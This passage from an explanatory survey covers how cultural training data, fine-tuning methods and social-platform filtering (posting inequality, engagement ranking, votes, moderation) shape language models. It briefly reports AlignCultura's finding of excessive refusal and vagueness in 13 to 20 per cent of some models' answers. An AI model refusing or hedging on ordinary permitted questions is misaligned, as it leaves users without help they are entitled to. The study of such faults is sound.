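Subject matter explains part of the drop. Mathematics makes up 42 per cent of the Dolci sample and 89 per cent of OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1 per cent of CulturaX. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects and kept its own cultural share within each subject, its overall cultural share would rise from 12 to about 26 per cent, which accounts for 14 of the 53 points between the two datasets. The rest comes from both a real shortage of cultural content and the effect of reading prompts instead of whole texts, but the published figures don't show how much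 each contributes.

The decline is also less steady than Sahu and colleagues describe. They write that preference data contains even less culture than instruction data, but their own figure for UltraFeedback, 18 per cent, is higher than the one for Dolci. Their most reliable finding is that reasoning data contains almost no culture.

### Training on the cultural examples alone

One remedy is supervised fine-tuning on only the cultural examples. The loss is −Σ log p(word | prompt, earlier words), which is the pretraining loss applied only to the example answers.

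Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual chat model with 3.35 billion weights, on 474,800 examples with a cultural tag. They selected these from 3.1 million examples made by translating 50,000 Dolci prompts into the model's 66 other languages. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on NormAd, the etiquette test, and fell by 5.0 points on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in eleven languages.

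Researchers call a loss of this kind forgetting. An adjustment that makes an answer about festivals more likely can disturb weights that arithmetic depends on, and the penalty does not include the damage because it covers only the new examples. The team trained and tested each version once, so small differences are unreliable. But the mathematics score fell in all eleven languages, including by 0.4 points in Russian and 9.2 in Japanese, so this loss is probably real.

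The reason for the small cultural gain is less clear. Translation may be part of it, since translating an English prompt into Amharic adds no Ethiopian material. Sahu and colleagues suspect that examples written for the purpose, such as CultureBank's, work better than examples filtered from a general collection. The language of the test also matters, as the same cultural training added 3.4 points when NormAd's questions were in English.

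### Adding markers to ordinary data

The alternative method keeps all 3.1 million examples and adds text labels to them. A prompt about writing to a boss in Korea ends with labels for its subject, its task, its sense of culture and the place, and the example answer begins with the same labels. The program deletes every label from the prompt in half of the examples, and it also drops about half of each example's labels at random. The model therefore has to learn to supply the labels itself, so users never need to type them. The method updates the weights as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

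| Test (accuracy, per cent) | Tiny Aya Global | Global, then cultural examples only | Tiny Aya Base, then all examples | Base, then all examples with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday knowledge) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

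Markers added 8.0 points on NormAd and 6.0 on BBQ, the source of the question about the two women at the courthouse. They lowered the BLEnD score by 1.0 and did not change the mathematics average. These changes are not directly comparable with the +0.2 and −5.0 for plain cultural tuning, because the two experiments started from different models. Plain cultural tuning started from Tiny Aya Global, which had already had larger and better chat training, while the markers were used in the first fine-tuning of the raw Tiny Aya Base. In absolute terms, the marker model is ahead only on NormAd. The model with plain cultural tuning matches it in mathematics and scores almost 20 points higher on BBQ. Nobody has yet shown what markers would add to a training mix as good as Global's.

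The 8-point gain also depends on the model answering without reasoning first. When Sahu and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, markers lowered the NormAd score from 68.6 to 64.7, while plain cultural tuning raised it slightly, from 72.6 to 73.0. Perhaps writing the markers works as very brief reasoning, which helps a model that would otherwise answer immediately but adds nothing to one that already reasons. Leading chatbots now mostly reason before they answer, so the results with reasoning may be more relevant. The average mathematics score also held steady only because changes in different languages offset each other, with Spanish falling by 12 points and Chinese rising by nearly 9.

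None of this training text came from social media. Dolci is a curated collection, partly synthetic, and the team translated it by machine.

### Preference tuning

In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) built preference-tuning pairs of answers to hostile questions, such as "How does Arab xenophobia prevent them from embracing new ideas and technologies?" They started with items from the World Values Survey, an international poll on moral, religious and political attitudes. They used a model without safety training to turn these into insulting questions, and kept the ones that GPT-4 and Perspective API rated as harmful. This produced 1,138 questions that could target any culture and 17,439 about one of eleven cultures, defined by language. They then added about 6,700 harmless questions and answers from CultureBank. Roughly a quarter of the questions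 therefore come from social data, and the rest from a survey and synthetic text.

In the procedure the paper describes, models wrote and judged the answers in the training pairs, although the abstract credits feedback from "diverse annotators". In one kind of pair, a Llama model instructed to be safe wrote the preferred answer, Mistral-7B instructed to be harmful wrote the rejected one, and a safety classifier checked both. In the other kind, two Llama models wrote safe answers and GPT-4 picked the better one. Seven students for each culture took part, but they vetted only the test questions. A model trained on these pairs learns to imitate the answers that Llama wrote and GPT-4 picked, which a Bengali or Arab reader may not find respectful.

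Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from such pairs without the separate scoring model described earlier. For a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model being trained gives to the whole answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and the constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Each logarithm measures how much more likely training has made an answer. This logarithm, multiplied by β, replaces the score r in the earlier formula.

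Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer 148 times as likely and the rejected one 148 times less likely. Such factors are normal because any given long answer starts with a tiny probability. The logarithms are now 5 and −5. Their difference is 10, and multiplying it by β gives 1, so σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

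However, the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It would be the same if the preferred answer became 148 times *less* likely, provided the rejected one became about 3.3 million times less likely. The lost probability then goes to answers that appear in no pair, which may be good or bad.

Banerjee and colleagues also used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which needs no frozen copy of the model. Its loss is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer plus a term that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. They measured the share of answers that GPT-4 and a safety classifier judged harmful, and human experts decided the cases where the two disagreed. The table gives the rates for single questions.

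| Harmful answers, per cent | Original | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi (4B), general questions | 9.3 | 32.6 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general questions | 17.7 | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, general questions | 36.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Phi (4B), culture-specific questions | 35.6 | 56.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B, culture-specific questions | 72.0 | 38.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, culture-specific questions | 35.0 | 14.1 | 2.2 |

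ORPO worked for all three models, while DPO made Phi much worse. Banerjee and colleagues attribute ORPO's lead to its penalty on unsafe answers, but DPO penalises rejected answers too. ORPO's supervised term seems a likelier cause, because it keeps the probability of the preferred answer high, which DPO does not ensure. This can't fully explain Phi's results, since its harmful answers in longer conversations fell from 35 to 5 per cent under DPO. The paper's headline result for Mistral, a fall from 71.96 to 3.07 per cent, compares numbers from different test sets. On the same set, the fall is slightly larger, to 2.35 per cent.

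Fine-tuning changed scores for general knowledge and mathematics by less than one point, so it does not always make a model forget what it knew. The rate of outright refusals on a standard set of harmless questions that sound dangerous also changed by less than one point.

The general test set is puzzling, though. Banerjee and colleagues kept only questions to which most of nine models had given harmful answers. That should guarantee an average rate of harmful answers above 50 per cent, but the average across the nine original models in their results is 27 per cent. The questions are also mostly insults phrased as questions. Learning to reject their premises is worthwhile, but it doesn't prepare a model for a user who hates Brexit and asks for the model's opinion.

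Kashyap, Dras and Naseem reused prompts from this collection to compare existing models in *AlignCultura* (2026). They sorted the prompts by UNESCO's categories of culture, expanded the rarer categories and produced 1,500 English items with answers by GPT-4.1. Their dataset, CULTURAX, is unrelated to the pretraining corpus of the same name. The two culturally fine-tuned models in the comparison were CultureLLM, trained on survey-derived material, and CulturePark, trained on simulated conversations between people from different cultures.

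Kashyap and colleagues found at least one cultural error in 36 per cent of CulturePark's answers and 55 per cent of those from the general model Qwen3-8B. They also counted excessive refusal and vagueness, which a harmfulness rate does not measure. This fault affected 13 per cent of CulturePark's answers and 20 per cent of Qwen's. The two models differ in more than their cultural training, so the gap may have other causes. About half of the test items concern festivals, and other models scored the answers. Two commercial models that have since been superseded, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or slightly exceeded CulturePark's overall score, which suggests that good general training can replace at least some cultural tuning.

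### Surveys, interference and separate adapters

Training on several cultures at once can cause interference. In one World Values Survey item, respondents rate how far they agree that making their parents proud is a main goal in life. If the typical answers differ between two countries, the same weights have to produce both. Unless the model learns to rely heavily on the country's name in the prompt, training pulls it towards an intermediate answer that matches neither country.

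Zhang and colleagues' CultureManager system gives each culture its own adapter. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while A and B at a rank of 8 together contain 65,536. A developer can therefore store adapters for dozens of cultures alongside one copy of the model.

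The training text is the synthetic material described in the last section, with about 1,000 examples per culture. When a post arrives, the base model picks the most relevant culture from a list, and the system loads that culture's adapter. If the model picks "others", the system loads no adapter.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on five cultures, though they mention ten in their abstract. Each culture had two tasks, such as finding abusive comments in Turkish. The scores below are averages of F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the abusive posts and rarely flags other posts. Two of the baselines are the same model fine-tuned on World Values Survey answers, one using answers from a single culture and the other using answers from all five.

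| Average F1 | Original | Cultural prompt, no training | Survey answers, one culture | Survey answers, all five | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 61.7 |

Training on survey answers did not reliably improve performance on other tasks. It made the Chinese results worse, and the score for detecting gender bias fell from 16.7 to 8.2. This fits Zhang and colleagues' doubts about survey questions, but the same kind of training added 12 points in Arabic and more than 8 in Turkish. A long prompt explaining anthropological ideas did better still in both of those languages and required no training. On Arabic offensive language, the prompt scored 76.2, compared with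 69.4 for CultureManager.

Pooling the five countries' survey answers lowered four of the five averages, by as much as 8 points in Turkish, a pattern consistent with interference. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an enlarged version of the survey data, pooling helped in Arabic, Bengali and Chinese and hurt only in Spanish and Turkish. Interference therefore seems to be a real but inconsistent risk, perhaps because the model learns the task well enough from a larger pool to make up for the conflicts.

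CultureManager's own gains have several sources. Its largest gain was 26 points in Arabic, but the prompt without training achieved a gain less than a point smaller. The gain of about 20 points in Chinese came as much from spam detection, which rose from 43.3 to 63.5, as from cultural tasks, and the gender-bias score varied by about 15 points between training runs. In Spanish, training directly on the tasks scored slightly higher than CultureManager, at 55.1. The router was right more than 95 per cent of the time on most tasks, but each culture's posts were in a different language, so it could have done this by recognising the language alone, which would not distinguish Mexican posts from Spanish ones.

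The gains also vary with model size. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, CultureManager added only 2.5 points in Arabic, where the original model already scored 65.1. It added almost 18 points in Bengali, because the larger model had started well below the smaller one.

### Learned soft prompts

A soft prompt changes even less of the model than an adapter. The developer places a few extra vectors before the user's words, where the model would normally receive written instructions in numerical form. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves all the original weights fixed. No one can read the resulting instruction, but it takes up almost no storage, and the developer can switch from one culture to another by swapping the vectors.

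Feng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Many Shores*, used soft prompts to create a committee of cultural "experts" from one base model. For each question, the system averages a vector for the topic with a vector for the user's background and activates the experts whose vectors are closest to the result. Another model then merges their replies. The study used World Values Survey data and 100 simulated users from 20 countries.

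They report that alignment rose from 0.208 to 0.820. Their score is the share of activated experts whose culture is on a list of relevant regions that the system itself generated. If four out of five experts come from those regions, the score is 0.8 whatever they write. This measure has little in common with the cultural alignment score defined earlier, which compares a model's answers with a population's. The result shows that the routing improved, but not whether a user from any of the 20 countries would find the answers more fitting.

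### Adapters generated from Reddit answers

Training a separate adapter for each culture requires data for each culture. *Zhyper* is designed to avoid this by generating adapters from written descriptions. It turns a description of, say, German culture into a vector, and a small network converts that vector into eight numbers, z, for each layer it adapts. The change to the layer's weights is A · diag(z) · B. All cultures share the matrices A and B, which define eight adjustments, and each number in z scales one of them. Training updates A, B and the small network but not the base model, Mistral-7B. Zhyper has 4.2 million trainable weights, compared with 55 million for T2L, a rival system that generates complete adapters of the same rank.

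The training text comes from the Reddit "Ask" forums, 14 for countries and five for larger regions. Each example pairs the title of a popular post with one of its three highest-voted comments, with up to 30,000 pairs per forum. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the cultural descriptions from samples of these pairs, and the team added commands such as "Write like a German". The table shows accuracy on CulturalBench for the model trained on country forums.

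| Method | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 55.9 | 32.4 |
| Instruction to play a person from the culture | 64.1 | 31.0 |
| One shared adapter | 65.4 | 28.8 |
| T2L | 64.6 | 33.1 |
| Zhyper | 68.8 | 38.0 |

On the easy version, the role-play instruction alone achieves nearly two thirds of Zhyper's gain. The hard version separates the methods better. The shared adapter's score fell there, and so did the score of adapters trained on one country at a time, which dropped from 35.0 to 31.8 on the countries they had trained on. Interference between cultures may explain part of the shared adapter's fall, but imitating Reddit comments seems to hurt strict true-or-false judgement even without it.

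Zhyper's gains were as large for countries without a forum in the training data as for those with one. Accuracy on the easy version rose by 13.9 points for countries without a forum and 11.5 for those with one, and on the hard version by 5.8 and 5.4 points respectively. The comments can hardly have supplied many facts about countries whose forums the model never saw. More likely, the training helped Mistral use knowledge it already had, or taught it how to handle questions of this type. This counts against the simplest argument for social data, that posts from a country supply the facts the model lacks about it.

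Zhyper is the only method in this section whose cultural training takes all its answers from people's posts. CultureManager and the markers use synthetic or curated text, the soft prompts use survey data and simulated users, and the Kaleidoscope preferences come mostly from a survey and answers written by models. Direct evidence about social data therefore comes mainly from Zhyper and CultureBank. In the Zhyper experiments, methods trained on the same Reddit answers scored from 28.8 to 38.0 on the hard test, so the adapter's design mattered at least as much as the posts. The Zhyper team did not filter the comments for accuracy and acknowledges that even the top-voted ones can contradict each other.

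## How platforms select the people and posts that reach the dataset

The Reddit answers used in *Zhyper* passed through several filters, so they are not a random sample of what Germans or Egyptians think. Someone had to join the site, find the forum and write an answer. Moderators had to leave it up, the site had to show it to readers, and enough of those readers had to vote for it. Each such filter can change whose views a dataset of posts contains.

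### Platform logic

The idea of platform logic, meaning a platform's rules and incentives, goes back to *Understanding Social Media Logic* (van Dijck and Poell, 2013), which described four elements of it.

Programmability is a platform's ability to use its code and interface to steer what people contribute, while users influence the flow in return. Reddit's owners can adjust the sorting, but anyone who starts a forum there decides who may post in it. Popularity covers the ways a platform promotes some people and topics. The platform uses the same tools to measure attention and to direct it, so a post on a trending list gains readers by being there. Connectivity links users to content, to each other and to advertisers, partly through users' own choices and partly through automatic recommendations. Datafication turns things that nobody used to count, such as friendship or approval, into data.

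Datafication makes social data convenient for developers because likes and votes are already counted. But platforms designed these counts for their own purposes. Van Dijck and Poell point out that Facebook's Like button collects quick, positive reactions rather than complex assessments. Their account is based on cases, and they did not intend the four elements as an exhaustive model. Most measurements of each filter's strength came later.

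### Who joins and who posts

Surveys are the best evidence on who joins social media platforms, because they also reach people who use none. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses two waves of the American National Election Studies, which sample addresses at random. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of people using no platform rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30. X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit have the most highly educated users.

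Posting is much more lopsided than membership. Törnberg weighted voters by how often they said they posted and found that Democrats led Republicans by about 45 points among posts on Twitter in 2020. By 2024, Republicans had a modest majority of posts, a swing of roughly 50 points, although the platform's users still leaned slightly Democratic. The national vote moved about six points over the same period. The exact size of the swing is uncertain because Törnberg converted answers like "multiple times per day" into rough monthly counts. Still, a developer who collected posts the same way in both years would have found opposite partisan majorities.

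The people who post most about politics are also the most hostile to the other side. Researchers call this hostility affective polarisation and measure it as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Törnberg found that people with a larger gap posted more about politics on both Facebook and X.

The largest count of individual activity comes from South Korea, where almost everyone has internet access and most people read online news on a single site, Naver News. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million users wrote under the site's most-read articles between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50 per cent of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15 per cent. On average, a commenter in the first group wrote about 17 times as much as one in the second. The figures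 exclude people who only read.

This inequality was greatest under political stories, increased with a story's popularity and spiked during presidential elections. This is a problem for cultural sensitivity because a developer looking for current disputes will find the most material where a few people write most of the comments. Frequent commenters were also more likely to write uncivil or hateful comments, according to an automatic classifier, but with samples this large, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

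Readers easily mistake the most active users for typical ones. In three nationally representative American studies, *People Overestimate How Many Social Media Users Post Harmful Content* found that participants thought 43 per cent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. Small, very active groups produce most of this material. beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content* quotes Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), who compare social media to a funhouse mirror and argue that norms tend to be more extreme online than offline, so people form false ideas of what others believe. Their paper reviews earlier research and does not report new measurements. People can check their impressions against their neighbours and colleagues, but a dataset of posts contains no such check.

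### What ranking promotes

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested which posts this favours on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 American users, the ten tweets that the algorithm would have put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The most recent tweets served as a baseline, because some people choose to follow angry accounts. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

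Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those from the baseline. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than a baseline tweet about 63% of the time. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents were each 0.24 standard deviations higher. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

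These ratings record how readers perceived the authors, and readers may exaggerate. In a field survey on Twitter, Brady found that readers inferred more outrage than authors reported. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets and found a similar pattern, so the difference between the two feeds is probably real even if readers overestimate the anger in both.

Users rated the tweets selected by the algorithm slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Reordering the tweets by what users said they wanted reduced hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from their political opponents. A dataset built from stated preferences could therefore be less hostile but more one-sided. However, the experiment had only about 20 tweets per user to reorder, so few civil tweets from opponents were available.

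More recent work on X helps explain the mismatch. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their personal values and compared the answers with their feeds (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, 2026). The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, because people often engage with what they dislike (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose the values they wanted in their feeds, and ranking posts by those values produced an order uncorrelated with the engagement-based one. Developers who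 treat a large number of replies as a sign of approval will therefore sometimes mistake dislike for approval.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of X's chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts a user follows, and its algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, several hundred American users ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

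| Posts on X | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal posts, but liberal posts were still about twice as common in these users' feeds. The loss of news may matter more for cultural sensitivity, because news posts often supply the dates, laws and events that an argument refers to. A collection with few news posts would contain reactions without much of their context. X can change its algorithm at any time, so these figures describe 2023 only.

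### What ranking does to the people who write

People who read a feed also write posts, so a feed that changed their opinions would also change later datasets. Gauthier and colleagues tested whether feeds change opinions by randomly assigning 4,965 users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

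Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users keep following them after switching it off. If this explanation is right, a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because earlier ranking has already shaped which accounts appear in it. The researchers can't rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure.

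Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension for ten days to move political posts up or down in X's feed if they expressed attitudes such as partisan animosity or support for political violence. The Decoder reports that 1,256 users took part during the 2024 American election campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the opposing party, and seeing more made them colder. The change was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, comparable to roughly three years of the national trend.

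A longer trial found a smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another added news from credible outlets. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between users' ratings of the two parties, which is part of the index, fell by about 1.5 points. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence, and they made users' reported experiences slightly worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that a platform could achieve more, partly because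 the trial's browser extension couldn't change feeds on phones.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found no effect on polarisation when users saw a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts or fewer like-minded sources. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* questions one of these results, arguing that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison was not with the usual feed.

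Together, the experiments show that ranking changes what people see much more than what they believe. An angrier feed, or a dataset drawn from it, is therefore weak evidence that society is angrier.

### Who gets the attention

Ranking affects a dataset most when the collector selects posts by popularity. Copying every post avoids this direct effect, though authors may still learn to write what succeeds. The two methods can produce very different datasets. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) examined 15,767 posts by 8,148 users. Accounts outside the news media wrote 80 per cent of the posts, so a random sample would consist mostly of their words. But the top 1 per cent of users, 81 accounts, received 61.5 per cent of all engagement, and a sample weighted by engagement would mostly reflect them.

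Selecting posts by popularity also changes which subjects the dataset covers. *Place and Political Behavior Online during the Los Angeles Blaze* (2026) grouped users who posted about the fires by their place in the network. A core of 2.5 per cent of users received 46 per cent of the reposts. This core belonged to a larger "viral" group in which 67 per cent of posts were political. A smaller "civic" group made up 12 per cent of users and wrote 25 per cent of the posts, but received only 19 per cent of the reposts. Of its posts, 37 per cent were political. Local users were over-represented in the areas of the network where people discussed taking part, while regional and national authors wrote much of the viral political content. A developer who kept only the most reposted material would learn more about how Americans argued over Los Angeles than about what people there were doing.

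### Votes as training labels

Developers can use Reddit votes both to find posts and as labels for preference tuning, treating the higher-scoring of two comments as the better answer. The best-known early example is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, which contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking and law. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes only pairs in which the higher-scoring comment is also the newer one.

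This rule removes the most obvious advantage of timing, but luck still matters. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor demonstrated this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a site where users shared and discussed news. They randomly gave 101,281 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25 per cent on average. Artificial downvotes had no significant effect on final scores because other users corrected them.

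An effect of that size can reverse a label. Suppose two comments would otherwise finish with 45 and 40 points. If a chance early upvote raises the second comment's score by 25 per cent, it finishes with 50 and becomes the "preferred" answer. In the experiment, this herding appeared in comments on politics and on culture and society, but not in those on economics or general news. Votes may therefore be least reliable on the subjects that matter most for cultural sensitivity.

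Even without herding, people upvote comments for different reasons. They may find a comment accurate or funny, see it near the top of the page, or agree with the side it defends. The score adds all these votes together, so in a thread about quiet Sundays in Germany, a well-argued religious objection could easily rank below a joke about lawnmowers. Like the scores used in preference tuning, the net score also hides disagreement. A comment with 300 upvotes and 290 downvotes has the same score as one with ten upvotes and no downvotes.

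Zhyper shows that developers still use votes in this way, although for supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. It selected both posts and answers by score, taking the top 20,000 posts in each forum. Votes therefore determined which questions entered the dataset and which answers the model learned to imitate.

### What moderators remove and collectors miss

The Zhyper team also dropped every pair whose post or comment had been deleted by its author or removed by a moderator. This respects people who withdrew their words, but it also lets moderators' decisions shape the dataset. Some removals are clearly justified. Van Dijck and Poell describe a Reddit forum that tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013 and falsely accused high school students. But moderators can also remove unwelcome opinions, and volunteer moderators differ in how they use that power.

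Moderation is the hardest of these filters to measure, because someone who collects the data later can often see that a comment is missing but not what it said. *PoliTok-DE* is a rare exception because it includes deleted TikTok posts. Without such records, a developer can't tell whether a view is missing because nobody held it, nobody posted it, or a moderator removed it.

The collector makes the final selection. The Zhyper team chose forums partly by how much data each contained. Its list left out Indonesia and Nigeria, two of the world's most populous countries. It included China, but the mainland blocks Reddit, so anyone answering for China either lives elsewhere or bypasses the block. The team also removed comments that linked to other websites or contained media, which probably excluded some of the best-sourced answers along with the memes.

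Much conversation is never available to collectors, and Törnberg notes that everyday communication is moving from open networks to group chats and messaging apps. People also move between public platforms. His data suggest that Democrats have shifted towards smaller networks such as Bluesky while Republicans have become more prominent on X. The political balance of posts collected from one platform can therefore change even if people's views stay the same.

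### How the filters combine

The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose 10 per cent of a population holds a certain view, these people post five times as often as everyone else, and the platform shows each of their posts to twice as many people. For every 100 people, the 10 who hold the view contribute 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 units of what readers see, and the other 90 contribute 90. Posts from the 10 per cent therefore make up 100/190, or about 53 per cent, of what readers see.

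The same calculation works for any group if it is written in odds, the ratio of those who hold a view to those who don't:

odds in the feed = odds in the population × posting ratio × visibility ratio

Here the odds rise from 1:9 in the population to 10:9 in the feed. Differences in posting alone would raise the view's share to 50/140, or 36 per cent, the same as in a random sample of all posts. If moderators then removed a fifth of the group's posts, its share of the feed would fall from 53 to 47 per cent.

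A posting ratio of five is plausible. Naver's heavy commenters wrote 17 times as much as its light ones, although those groups were defined by how much they commented, not by their opinions. A visibility ratio of two is high for political leaning on X, where the algorithm increased the share of conservative posts by about a fifth. With a ratio of 1.2, the view would make up 40 per cent of the feed. But two may be far too low for a dataset selected by reposts, since the core users in the Los Angeles study received about 18 times their share.

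A developer who knew both ratios could divide them out and recover the original 10 per cent, but the posts alone don't reveal the ratios. In the feed, this minority would look the same as a real majority of 53 per cent whose members post as often as everyone else and get no extra visibility.

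## What models learn from popular posts and from competing for attention

Popular posts can give a model a wrong idea of who holds which view, and they can also affect how it writes. They tend to be short and often angry, and training may pass on that style along with the content. Popularity can influence a model in two ways. In the first, developers train the model on posts that a platform's users have already made popular, and it learns to predict those posts without being given the likes. In the second, the model writes its own posts, an audience picks the ones it prefers, and training makes similar posts more likely. The second method rewards approval, and the model can end up making claims that no person ever posted.

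### Popular tweets as training text

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, tested the first route on posts from Twitter, now X. "Brain rot" is slang for the supposed effects on people of consuming too much trivial online content.

The main definition of junk is based on a tweet's length and its popularity, measured as the total of its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Junk tweets had a popularity above 500 and fewer than 30 tokens, while control tweets had a popularity of 500 or less and more than 100 tokens. For the second definition, based on semantic quality, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into junk, such as conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about holidays, and high-quality posts that were well sourced or carefully reasoned. Its labels matched human judgement in 76 per cent of a sample.

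Every training set contained 1.22 million tokens, because there were only enough long, unpopular tweets to make a set of that size. Only 1.3 per cent of tweets in the source collection exceeded 100 tokens, and about half had 30 or fewer.

Xing and colleagues continued pretraining four chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of these sets that ranged from 0 to 100 per cent junk. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers, so that it would still respond to instructions. The comparison model received the same 5,000 examples but no tweets.

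### The cost of any tweets and the added cost of popular ones

The table shows three of the tests for Llama 3 8B. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice questions in school science, given here with an instruction to reason step by step. RULER tests how well a model finds and tracks information in long texts. For AdvBench, GPT-4o rated how risky the model's replies to harmful requests were. The score is the average rating rescaled to 100, so 88.8 does not mean that the model obeyed 88.8 per cent of the requests.

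| Extra training text | Science reasoning | Long texts | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long, unpopular tweets (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on the control tweets lowered the model's science score by 5.1 points, and training on the short, popular tweets lowered it by 14.9 points more than that. On harmful requests, the control tweets raised the risk score by 6.6 points, and the short, popular ones raised it by 20.8 points more than the control tweets did. The 20.8 figure is uncertain because the revised paper gives two sets of control results. The table uses those in the appendix. With the main text's control results, 74.9 for science and 77.6 for risk, the difference in risk is only 11.2 points.

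Random tweets are closer to what a developer would collect without selecting. Training on them lowered science scores no more than training on ordinary web pages did, so that loss may come from this kind of extra training itself. On long texts, however, scores fell by 17.5 points with random tweets and 3.6 with web pages. The larger drop is more likely to come from the shortness of most tweets. Popularity can hardly be the reason, since fewer than 3 per cent of the tweets in the collection had a popularity above 500.

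Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models.

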